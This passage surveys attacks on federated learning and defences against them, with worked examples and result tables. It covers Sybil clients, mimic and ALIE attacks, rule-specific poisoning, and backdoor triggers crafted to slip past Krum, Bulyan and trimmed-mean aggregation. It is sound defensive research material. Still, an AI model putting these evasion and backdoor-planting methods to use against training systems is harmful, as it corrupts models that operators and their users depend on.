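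Fake clients have no genuine training data, but they receive the current model w. In Cao and Gong's attack, the attacker picks a useless model w′ at random, and every fake client sends λ(w′ − w), where λ is a large number. Because w′ stays the same, these updates add up over many rounds instead of cancelling. Adding one fake client for every ten genuine ones reduced the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean by 32% on a dataset of shopping records, even though the server was given the number of fake clients in each round. So attackers can do serious damage without a majority, although a majority makes their task easier.

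Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested what happens as Sybils approach a majority. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They scored the model by the probability that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. Five Sybils that trained on real records with reversed labels did little harm under Krum, which scored 0.889. With ten Sybils the score fell to 0.113, so the model usually gave the higher risk to the patient who survived. The median and the trimmed mean failed in the same way.

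Controlling half of the clients is not always enough for an attacker to succeed. When ten Sybils sent a common random vector with different noise added to each copy, Krum still scored 0.897. The noisy updates lay far from one another, so none had close neighbours. To exploit a majority rule, Sybils need to send similar updates, which may also make them easier to detect.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) proposes a defence called FoolsGold, which treats close agreement as a sign of attack and gives little weight to clients whose past updates are too similar. It does not require an honest majority or a known number of Sybils. In Tertulino and colleagues' hospital tests, it scored 0.888 even when identical Sybils made up 60% of participants. But just five Sybils with enough added noise reduced its score to 0.464, because the honest hospitals resembled one another more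 than the Sybils did, so FoolsGold suppressed the hospitals. The 2018 paper had reported good results against Sybils that added "intelligent noise". Tertulino and colleagues left out an optional part of the defence that weights some model features more heavily, so their result applies only to its core rule.

Other measures limit registration. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) mentions systems that manage identities or cap the number of new clients per round. A cap mainly delays an attacker, since a limit of ten new clients per round still allows up to 1,000 Sybils in 100 rounds.

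Identity checks are stronger where an authority already knows the participants. In the system that Tertulino and colleagues built, a body such as a medical licensing board gives each hospital a digital credential, and the server ignores updates from anyone without one. This kept out every Sybil, and the score remained at its attack-free level of about 0.87 even when Sybils were 60% of those trying to take part. The method relies on an honest issuer, and it can't stop a licensed hospital from poisoning its own updates. When the two largest hospitals reversed their labels, the average score fell to 0.411 with plain averaging but was 0.893 with the median. The identity check provides the honest majority that the median needs, but the check would be harder to apply to a phone app that anyone can install.

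### Keeping several models

*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs neither an honest majority nor clean data on the server. It uses list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns several answers and guarantees only that at least one is acceptable. This avoids the problem of two equal groups of clients sending 1 and −1, because a list of both numbers includes the right one.

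The server keeps a list of q models. In each round:

1. The server picks one model and one client at random. The client trains the model and returns its update.
2. The server adds the new model to the list and sends all q + 1 models to every client.
3. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest error on its own data. Byzantine clients vote as they like.
4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

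If the honest share is at least γ, then q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down. Suppose 14 of 35 clients are honest, so γ = 0.4 and q = 2. Each vote has three candidate models. If all honest clients choose the same good model, it gets at least 14 votes. To put it last, the 21 Byzantine clients would need at least 28 votes, 14 for each of the other two models.

In tests with these numbers on handwritten characters, Liu and colleagues obtained at least 71% accuracy with a neural network under each of six attacks using LiD-FL. Plain averaging, the median, the geometric median and norm clipping each fell to 5% or less under several of the attacks. Against random noise, however, norm clipping reached 78%, compared with 71% for LiD-FL.

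The method makes slow progress because only one client trains in each round. With γ = 0.4 and q = 2, the chance that the server picks both the best model and an honest client may be as low as 20%. At these values, the convergence proof requires each honest client's estimate of a model's error to be accurate at least 94% of the time. The proof also assumes that the error surface has a single lowest point and that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Hospitals with different patients may prefer different models, which would split the honest clients' votes.

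LiD-FL replaces the assumption of an honest majority with a known lower limit on the share of clients that are honest. In an open system, Sybils can make that limit very low. If only 1% of clients are honest, the server needs at least 100 models and must send them all to every client in each round. At the end, each client must still use its own data to decide which model to trust.

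## Whether honest updates resemble one another

Majority-subset selection treats an update far from the others as a likely attack. But honest updates can be far apart when clients' data differ, and attackers can send updates that are close together.

### Losing an honest minority

Suppose ten clients are all honest, but the server is configured to tolerate f = 4 attackers. Six clients send the update (1, 0) and four send (0, 1), so the honest average is (0.6, 0.4). Minimum-diameter averaging selects the group of six updates with the smallest diameter. The six identical updates have a diameter of 0 and every other group of six has a diameter of 1.41, so the server obtains (1, 0) and the other four clients have no influence on the model.

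More rounds of training don't help. Suppose the model has two parameters, both starting at 0. The six clients need the first parameter to be 1, the four need the second to be 1, and neither group is affected by the other's parameter. After one round the first parameter is 1, so the six clients now send (0, 0), while the four still send (0, 1). Because the six updates are again identical, the server keeps them and obtains (0, 0), and training stops at (1, 0). The model (1, 1) would have suited all ten clients, and plain averaging would have approached it. With f = 2 the server would have to keep eight updates, at least two of them from the minority, and the second parameter would keep rising. The minority loses all its influence only when f is at least as large as the minority.

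Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that robust rules can fail even without attackers, using MNIST with 20 clients. They made each successive digit rarer and split the data so that clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. Their accuracy was still fairly high, presumably because those digits dominate the test set too. When clients held similar data, Krum and the median both reached about 98%. Larger batches would not have closed the gap, because they reduce the noise in each client's update but not the differences between clients.

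A test of FABA, which removes the updates farthest from the average, shows a similar loss of accuracy on balanced data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST with ten clients. In the most extreme split, nearly all examples of each digit went to a single client. Without poisoning, plain averaging reached 94.6% accuracy and FABA 86.8%. FABA removed one client per round, and each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so a drop of about this size would be expected if the server kept removing the same client.

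Measured distances between updates also contradict the premise. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) reports distances from round 100 of training on CIFAR-10, with ten clients holding very different data and three attackers reversing the sign of their own updates. One honest client's update was closer to an attacker's than to another honest client's. In a related test on characters handwritten by different people, 30 of the 100 clients were attackers. Plain averaging reached 87.3% accuracy against sign reversal, while all six defences in the comparison scored between 79% and 83%.

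### Copying one honest client

An attacker can exploit the differences between honest updates without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, all the attackers copy the same honest client's update in every round.

Suppose four honest clients send (1, 0) and four send (0, 1), so the honest average is (0.5, 0.5). Two attackers copy the (1, 0) update. The server receives the same ten updates as in the first example and, with f = 4, again gets (1, 0). This is 0.71 away from the honest average, while the plain average of all ten updates, (0.6, 0.4), is only 0.14 away. Inspecting the updates more closely can't expose the attackers, because their updates are identical to those of four honest clients.

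Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 25 clients, five of them attackers, on a balanced version of MNIST. When the clients held different digits, accuracy was 37.3% with Krum, 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 78.9% with the geometric median, compared with 92.7% with plain averaging. When clients held similar data, every rule stayed above 90%, so the attack depends almost entirely on differences between the clients' data.

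An attacker can copy its target's update exactly only if it sees that update before sending its own. The theory allows this, but a client in a real system normally sees only the model that the server sends out. An attacker with data like the target's could still produce a rough copy by training honestly on that data.

It also matters which honest update the attackers copy. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), they copy an honest outlier with many other honest updates around it, which makes the copies harder to detect. This attack was often the most damaging of the five the paper tested, even when the server mixed updates before applying a robust rule.

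### False labels and plain averaging

Plain averaging offers no protection against a client that can send any update, but some attackers can only change labels. For example, users of a company's spam filter might mark spam as legitimate, while the company's own software does the training. Peng and colleagues prove that plain averaging can be a good defence against such attackers.

Let δ be the share of poisoned clients, h the average of the honest updates and p the average of the poisoned ones. The plain average of all updates is (1 − δ)h + δp, which differs from h by δ(p − h). If no poisoned update is farther than A from h, the error is at most δA. A client that can send any update can make A as large as it likes, but a client that can only falsify its labels cannot. For softmax regression, a simple classifier that computes class probabilities from weighted sums of pixel values, Peng and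 colleagues prove a limit on the length of a client's gradient. The limit depends on the images and the number of classes, and it holds however many labels are false.

A robust rule's error is at most ρξ, where ξ is the largest distance from any honest update to h, and ρ depends on the rule. For δ below one third, no rule can have ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ). If 10% of clients are poisoned, this lower limit is 0.125, compared with a factor of 0.1 for plain averaging. If 30% are poisoned, the limit is 0.75, compared with 0.3 for plain averaging. When clients' data are very different, ξ is about as large as A, so plain averaging has the better guarantee.

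The same comparison carries over to training, where part of the error remains however many rounds there are. Apart from constant factors, the bounds on this part, for the squared gradient and with A of the same order as ξ, are:

| Rule | Bound on the lasting error |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | δ²ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² |
| FABA | δ²ξ² / (1 − 3δ)² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² |
| Best possible | δ²ξ² |

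The theorem gives plain averaging less of an advantage than the paper's title suggests. With few poisoned clients, the error bounds for the trimmed mean and FABA also have the best possible order. Plain averaging has a clear advantage only for larger δ, when the other two bounds grow without limit. Even then, the theorem compares only upper bounds, and actual errors may be much smaller.

In the MNIST experiments, one of the ten clients was poisoned and changed each of its labels b to 9 − b with some probability. The table shows accuracy when that client changed none of its labels and when it changed all of them. The LFighter defence clusters updates and discards the smaller, denser cluster.

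| Difference between clients' data | Changed labels | Plain averaging | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Small | All | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Large | None | 94.1% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Large | All | 83.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| Extreme | None | 94.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| Extreme | All | 85.1% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

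Plain averaging did best in the extreme split. False labels lowered its accuracy there by about ten points, close to the loss from getting one digit wrong, and no rule can learn a digit if the only client that has it mislabels it. FABA lost about ten points more, as would happen if it also excluded an honest client. But when the differences between clients were large rather than extreme, FABA and LFighter identified the poisoned client and beat plain averaging by 11 points. So heterogeneity alone doesn't determine which rule is best.

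### Majority-dominant rules

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the property that causes this exclusion. An aggregation rule is majority-dominant if it returns z whenever more than half of its inputs are honest and all the honest inputs equal z. The trimmed mean, FABA and minimum-diameter averaging are majority-dominant, but centred clipping is not.

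Any six of ten clients might be the honest ones, so a majority-dominant rule that allows for four attackers has to return (1, 0) in the first example and ignore the other four clients, even if they are honest too.

The 2026 paper studies networks without a server, in which each client combines its own model with those of its neighbours. A poisoned client can therefore have more influence in some parts of the network than in others. The global contamination rate is the share of poisoned clients in the whole network, and the local rate is the largest share of poisoned clients among any honest client's inputs. Plain averaging becomes a weighted mean over neighbours, with weights that give every client the same total influence.

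When clients' data differ greatly, the lasting error of the best majority-dominant rule is proportional to the square of the local rate, while the weighted mean's is proportional to the square of the global rate. In one test network, a fan-shaped graph, one of ten clients was poisoned but supplied a third of some clients' inputs, so the local rate was 3.3 times the global rate and its square was 11 times as large. The weighted mean also has an advantage when honest clients can reach one another only through a poisoned client, because a robust rule that rejects the poisoned client's model separates them from one another. Sparse connections together with a high local rate cause a similar problem.

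Peng and colleagues tested these conditions with softmax regression on MNIST and a larger image model on CIFAR-100. When clients held very different data, the weighted mean did best on both the fan and a line-shaped network in which the poisoned client separated the honest ones. When clients held similar data, robust rules did better on the fan. With a central server, the local and global rates are equal, so the advantage that depends on network shape disappears.

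All these results require poisoned clients to run the training software as instructed, so plain averaging is reasonable only if something other than the aggregation rule stops clients from altering their updates.

### Close agreement as a warning sign

FoolsGold reverses the premise about similarity. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, argue that honest clients with different data will send diverse updates, while Sybils with a common aim will send similar ones. The server weights the clients in four steps:

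1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. Random batches can make two Sybils' updates differ in one round, but the differences tend to cancel in the sum.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of sums and notes each client's highest value. An optional setting gives more weight to the model features that matter most for its predictions.
3. It reduces the similarity counted against a client if the other client in the pair has a closer match elsewhere. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble a Sybil.
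4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, rescales the results so that the largest is 1, and pushes values towards 0 or 1 to obtain the weights.

With the standard setting, if some other client has a similarity of zero, a client gets no weight when its similarity is above about 0.62 and full weight when it is below about 0.38.

Fung and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, and up to nine Sybils that labelled ones as sevens. FoolsGold prevented the attack even with nine Sybils. Multi-Krum did especially badly, although the server knew the number of Sybils. The Sybils' updates were closer together than the honest clients' updates, so Multi-Krum removed honest ones. FoolsGold also worked against five Sybils when honest clients had similar data. On both digits and faces, at most 1.2% of the targeted images received the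 false label.

FoolsGold looks for clients with similar updates, so it is weakest against a single attacker. On network traffic data, it also penalised an honest client because its updates resembled the attacker's. Sybils can avoid detection by adding noise that cancels out when their updates are summed. For example, two Sybils trying to push the model towards (1, 0) can send (1, 5) and (1, −5). The cosine similarity of these updates is −0.92, but they add up to (2, 0). Giving more weight to important features when measuring similarity helps if the noise is in unimportant ones.

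FoolsGold and FLAME can keep opposite sets of clients when given the same updates. Suppose that in the first round four clients send (1, 0, 0, 0), and three others send (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). FLAME finds a cluster of four out of seven, keeps it and rejects the other three. FoolsGold gives the four weight 0, because each has a similarity of 1 with another client, and gives the other three full weight, because each has a similarity of 0 with every other client.

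Either defence can be correct, depending on who sent the updates. The four similar updates may come from phones whose owners type similar messages, and the other three from attackers acting separately. Or the four may come from Sybils that outnumber three hospitals treating different patients. To choose between the defences, an operator needs to know how alike honest clients are, and can't learn this from the updates.

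### ProDiGy's two scores

ProDiGy, by Ergisi and colleagues, rewards an update for lying near many others but penalises it for having near-identical neighbours. The server computes two scores for each client:

1. The proximity score is 1 divided by the sum of squared distances to the other updates, leaving out the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest. Attackers thus gain nothing from their closeness to one another.
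2. The dissimilarity score covers the update and its f − 1 nearest neighbours. It is the standard deviation of this small group divided by the length of its average.

The server multiplies the two scores, excludes the f clients with the lowest products and averages the rest, using the products as weights.

In the earlier example of seven numbers (0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.7 and two values of −5), with f = 2, each −5 has a dissimilarity score of zero because the other −5 is identical to it. ProDiGy therefore excludes both and returns about 1.17, close to the honest average of 1.16. If both attackers send 0.3 instead, ProDiGy again excludes their values and returns about 1.1, whereas minimum-diameter averaging returned 0.70.

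Attackers can exploit the second score by sending slightly different updates. If they send 0.2 and 0.4, their dissimilarity scores are high, and the server excludes the honest 1.1 and 1.2 instead. It obtains 0.67, while minimum-diameter averaging would return 0.90. In the mimic attack, the formula gives exact copies a score of zero, but with f attackers, the honest client they copied also gets zero. Ergisi and colleagues did not test this attack.

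Tests of ProDiGy included ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), an attack that hides poisoned updates within the spread of honest ones. On CIFAR-10, with three attackers among ten clients and very different data across clients, ProDiGy reached 66.1% accuracy when clients took ten training steps per round. None of the five competing defences exceeded 23.7%. ProDiGy did worst against sign reversal, scoring 61.5% while the others scored 66% to 69%. Its worst result across the attacks was therefore much better than theirs, although it did not do best against every attack. ProDiGy has no proof of robustness yet, and it works best when the server knows the number of attackers.

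### Mixing updates before selection

A server can also make updates more alike before it applies a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) fall into the same pair, their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the minority's data can influence the model even if the server discards the most extreme averages. Because the groups change every round, no client is likely to remain excluded.

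The following table gives accuracy with and without pairs (s = 2) in the two MNIST tests described above, with different digits at different clients:

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
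| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped the three rules that needed it, but Krum remained far behind plain averaging under the mimic attack. Bucketing also lets one attacker spoil a whole group. With 25 clients and five attackers, pairs give 13 averages, of which up to five can be poisoned, so the poisoned share may rise from 20% to 38%. Groups of three would give nine averages, and five poisoned ones would be a majority. Allouah and colleagues add that bucketing reduces the differences only on average over many shuffles. An unlucky shuffle may not reduce them at all, which gives attackers their best chance in that round.

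Centred clipping did well without any mixing, and it doesn't select a subset. But *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that outliers bias its result, and that the bias grows with both heterogeneity and the share of attackers. In an example with ten honest points around (0, 0) and nine poisoned ones around (10, 10), centred clipping drifts away from the honest average even when it starts there. The paper's replacement gives no weight to updates beyond a certain distance, so it does select a subset. The right distance depends on how spread out the honest updates are, which the server has to estimate.

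Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. With the ten honest clients from the earlier example and f = 2, each (1, 0) becomes the average of six copies of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1), which is (0.75, 0.25). Each (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5). Krum then returns (0.75, 0.25), which is 0.21 from the honest average. Without mixing, it would return (1, 0), which is 0.57 away.

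Mixing doesn't help if f is as large as the minority. With f = 4, the six updates nearest to each (1, 0) are all (1, 0), so mixing leaves it unchanged, and minimum-diameter averaging still returns (1, 0).

In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, nearest-neighbour mixing gave consistently smaller errors than bucketing, though it takes more computation. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that mixing improves a rule's guarantee when the share of attackers is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. This limit is always below one ninth. Mixing may still help above it, but the proof does not cover that case. Ergisi and colleagues combined mixing with all five competing defences, which then performed almost as well as plain averaging, or slightly better, when there were no attacks. Mixing was not enough against ALIE with 30% attackers and very different data.

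### Momentum and lasting differences

Momentum, in which clients send running averages of their gradients, reduces the random variation among honest updates but not the variation that comes from clients having different data. With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9, each update averages gradients from roughly ten rounds.

Suppose the gradients of half the honest clients average 1, those of the other half average −1, and random batches add noise with variance 4. The total variance is 1 + 4 = 5. While the model hardly changes, momentum multiplies the noise variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). The total therefore falls to 1.21 for β = 0.9 and to 1.02 for β = 0.99, but it can't fall below 1, the variance between clients.

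Results for Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing show the same limit. In these CIFAR-10 tests by Ergisi and colleagues, three of ten clients used ALIE:

| Clients' data | Training steps per round | Accuracy without momentum | Accuracy with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 1 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Similar | 10 | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| Very different | 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Very different | 10 | 14.1% | 18.8% |

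Momentum kept training from failing when clients had similar data but barely helped when their data differed. In the latter setting, ProDiGy's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 57.2% with momentum.

The lasting differences between honest updates can disappear if one model fits every honest client's data, because those updates shrink to zero as training approaches that model. Poisoned updates then stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error can vanish in this case if the variance of honest gradients is at most a small multiple of the squared length of their average. They consider models that fit every honest client's data typical of modern deep learning.

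The ten-client example shows why the multiple has to be small. The model (1, 1) fits all ten clients, yet training stopped at (1, 0), where the honest variance is 1.5 times the squared length of the average. If 40% of clients are attackers, the theorem allows a multiple of only about 0.04, even if the constant in the aggregation rule's error bound is as low as 1.

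## Whether an update close to the majority is harmless

Majority-subset selection can let some poisoned updates through and still protect the model, as long as updates close to the majority do little harm. In the seven-number example, the honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.7, which average 1.16. Suppose both attackers send 0.7 instead of −5. The tightest five numbers are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, so minimum-diameter averaging keeps both poisoned values, drops the honest 1.2 and 1.7, and returns 0.86. Multi-Krum makes the same selection when it averages five updates. Plain averaging of all seven numbers gives 1.03, which is closer to the honest average.

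The attackers' 0.7 is nearer to the honest average than the honest 1.7 is, so a limit on that distance that excluded 0.7 would exclude an honest client as well. The attackers can do more harm by moving a little further out:

| Number both attackers send | Minimum-diameter averaging | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.16 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.03 |

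A sensitivity curve shows how far an added data point moves an estimate, depending on the point's value. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, define the best poisoned update as the one at the curve's highest point. The curve rises without limit for plain averaging, but for minimum-diameter averaging it peaks just before the server starts to reject the attackers' numbers, which happens at 0.2 here.

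An error of 0.3 matters more when the honest average is small. If we subtract 1 from all seven numbers, the honest average becomes 0.16 and the attackers send −0.3. The distances between the numbers don't change, so the server keeps the same clients and now returns −0.14, which moves the model in the wrong direction. Honest updates often look like this late in training, when their average has shrunk but the differences between them have not.

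### Small shifts within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can keep their updates within the spread of honest updates and still badly damage a model. In this attack, usually called ALIE, all the attackers send the same update, which is an estimate of the honest average with every parameter shifted by a fixed number of standard deviations. For any one parameter, a few honest clients' values are likely to lie even further from the average, so the poisoned value does not stand out. If clients hold similar data, the attackers can estimate the average and standard deviations from the clients they control, without seeing anyone else's update.

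Such shifts can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters by half a standard deviation in each round, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. A full standard deviation lowered it to 20.9%. On the easier MNIST digits, the same shifts lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%, respectively. Baruch and colleagues expected the larger drop on CIFAR-10 because honest clients' parameters vary more on a harder task, which makes a standard deviation larger.

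In the main CIFAR-10 test, about 20% of 51 clients were attackers, and they shifted their parameters by one standard deviation:

| Rule | Share of normal accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the attack. If a fifth of the clients shift a parameter by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Selection gives the attackers more weight when it keeps them and drops honest clients. Krum returns a single update, so whenever it picks a poisoned one, the model receives the whole shift. Accuracy under Krum fell by a third even when only 5% of clients were malicious.

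Bulyan can also raise the attackers' share of the updates. In the MNIST test, 12 of the 51 clients (24%) were attackers. Bulyan's first filter keeps 27 updates, and if all 12 attackers' updates are among them, the attackers' share rises to 44%. For each parameter, the second filter then averages only the three values nearest the median, and all three may come from attackers.

Baruch and colleagues don't recommend plain averaging, because a single client can control the average by sending a huge update. They also point out that an attacker who doesn't know the server's aggregation rule could use one client for this cruder attack and the rest for ALIE.

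### Why many parameters give attackers room

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest clients' values for each parameter vary independently around the honest average with a standard deviation of 0.001. The squared distance between two updates is the sum of their squared differences over all parameters, so an honest update's squared distance from the average is about 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1, and the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2.

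If an attacker sends the honest average plus a shift of length s, the squared distance from this poisoned update to each honest update is about 1 + s². When s = 1, the poisoned update is about as close to each honest update as honest updates are to one another, with a squared distance of about 2 in both cases.

A shift of one standard deviation in every parameter, as in ALIE, can have the same length as a shift of a thousand standard deviations in a single parameter, so distance alone does not distinguish them. Bulyan's second filter would stop the large change to one parameter, but small changes to every parameter can pass it.

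With only one parameter, attackers have much less room. In the seven-number example, the honest numbers differ by at most 0.9. An attacker who stays within 0.9 of every honest number has to send a number between 0.8 and 1.7, which is the range of the honest numbers.

Attackers who send identical updates gain a further advantage, because the distances between them are zero. Take 100 clients, 20 of them attackers with the shift of length 1. Krum's score adds up squared distances to the 78 nearest neighbours:

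- For an attacker, 19 neighbours are copies at distance zero and 59 are honest, so the score is 59 × 2 = 118.
- For an honest client, all 78 squared distances are about 2, so the score is 156.

Multi-Krum with 80 selected updates therefore keeps the updates from all 20 attackers and drops those from 20 honest clients. In real networks the parameters do not vary independently, so the exact numbers will differ.

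### Reversing the direction of progress

Suppose the honest average in this example has length 0.2, and the attackers shift their updates by 1 in the opposite direction, so each poisoned update has length 0.8 and points backwards. Krum selects one of these and moves the model back by 0.8. Multi-Krum averages 60 honest updates and 20 poisoned ones, so its result along the honest direction is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05, slightly backwards, while plain averaging gives zero.

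Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argue in *Fall of Empires* that limiting the distance between the server's result and the true gradient isn't enough, because training makes progress only if the two point in broadly the same direction. To exploit this, their attackers send the honest average multiplied by a negative number, −ε. In one example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum selects the update with the lowest score. The attackers' score is 0.024 and the lowest honest score is 0.030, so Krum returns −0.1.

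Guerraoui and colleagues write ALIE and the attack of Xie and colleagues in the same form, as an estimate of the honest average plus a multiple of an attack direction. In ALIE, the direction is the vector of the parameters' standard deviations, and in the other attack it is the negative of the honest average.

An attacker has to choose ε to suit the aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 11 of them attackers, Krum failed when ε was small or equal to 1 but withstood a large ε. Blanchard and colleagues had found Krum robust to reversed updates because they tested very long ones, which Krum easily rejects. The coordinate-wise median is more vulnerable to large values of ε. If three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1.

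These results do not contradict the older proofs. With 25 clients and f = 11, the guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues applies only when the true gradient is at least 59 times as long as the standard deviation of the honest updates. Xie and colleagues also prove that Krum can fail, but their proof needs more than 20 honest clients for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. Krum failed in the experiment with only 14 honest clients, so it can also fail outside the conditions of the proof, although the share of attackers in the experiment was high, at 44%.

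### Fitting the attack to the rule

Fang and colleagues compute the poisoned updates separately for each aggregation rule. In every round, they look for updates that push the server's result as far as possible against the direction the model would otherwise have moved. For Krum, this means finding a harmful update that still gets the lowest score. On MNIST, their attack raised the error rate of a neural network trained with Krum from 11% to 75%. The attack also works against Bulyan when Bulyan uses Krum as its first filter. Poisoning the training data had little success against these defences.

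These results don't disprove the rules' convergence theorems either. Fang and colleagues point out that such theorems often establish only how fast the error shrinks as the amount of data grows, ignoring constant factors. An error a hundred times as large can therefore satisfy the same theorem.

An attacker may know the rule because the operator has published it to gain users' trust, but keeping it secret may not help much. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr choose a harmful direction and then search for the longest step in that direction that the server will accept. They limit the step to a small ball around the honest updates when the attacker doesn't know the rule, reasoning that any robust rule accepts updates there.

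In a test on CIFAR-10 where the attackers couldn't see honest clients' updates, the version of the attack fitted to the server's rule lowered accuracy by 45.6 percentage points. The version that did not use the rule lowered it by 44.5, so keeping the rule secret would have reduced the loss by only about one point. ALIE lowered accuracy by 30.0 points, and the attack of Fang and colleagues lowered it by 11.8.

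The two groups disagree about how well the older attack works when the attacker doesn't know the rule. Fang and colleagues found that updates designed for one rule could also damage models trained with another, to varying degrees. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that the attack had no noticeable effect without knowledge of the rule. Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that the attack worked on the artificially divided datasets Fang and colleagues had used, but poorly when clients' data were similar or very unbalanced.

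### How small errors add up

An error that does little harm in one round can become serious if it recurs. Suppose the attackers shift each round's result by 0.01. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 1 if they all point in the same direction, but only to about 0.1 if each points in a new random direction, because random shifts mostly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

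Honest clients' updates also limit how far the model drifts. If the seven numbers are target values for a model with one parameter, and the attackers claim a target of 0.7, training settles at 0.86 and the error stays at 0.30. As the model moves further from the honest clients' targets, their updates pull it back harder, until they balance the attackers' updates. This correction is much weaker for changes that hardly affect the model's error on honest data, so drift in those directions can continue for many rounds.

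Newer attacks therefore coordinate their updates over time. Schroth and colleagues choose each round's poisoned update partly by how well its effect lines up with the previous round's effect. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, attribute the weakness of earlier attacks to malicious clients' updates being consistent with one another only within a round. Their attack also keeps the updates consistent across rounds, and it needs no knowledge of genuine clients' updates or data. Cao and Gong's fake clients do something similar by always pulling the global model towards the same useless model.

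### Backdoors need little movement

A backdoor is well suited to small shifts because honest clients' data contain few or no images with the trigger, so honest training does little to correct the model's response to it. The attacker also doesn't have to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary images, which would require a much larger change.

Baruch and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model assign images with a bright square in the top left corner to one chosen class. About 24% of the clients were malicious, and they shifted each parameter by at most 0.2 standard deviations. In the table, backdoor success is the share of images with the square that the model assigned to the chosen class. Without an attack, accuracy was 96.1% on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10.

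| Rule | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

An operator who didn't know what accuracy to expect would probably not notice the losses. Plain averaging resisted this backdoor by diluting it, but when the attackers on MNIST used shifts of up to one standard deviation, backdoor success under plain averaging reached 100%, with accuracy still at 95.6%.

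*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents a backdoor attack designed around Krum's selection rule. The attackers know that the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum but can't see honest updates. They train several clean models on their own data to estimate where honest updates will lie, then adjust the poisoned update so that it falls in the densest part of that region while keeping the backdoor.

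In the main test, on CIFAR-10, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, three of them malicious, and set f to three. The table gives results after 100 rounds. Simple scaling enlarges a poisoned update to give it more influence, while constrain-and-scale, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, also limits how unusual the update looks.

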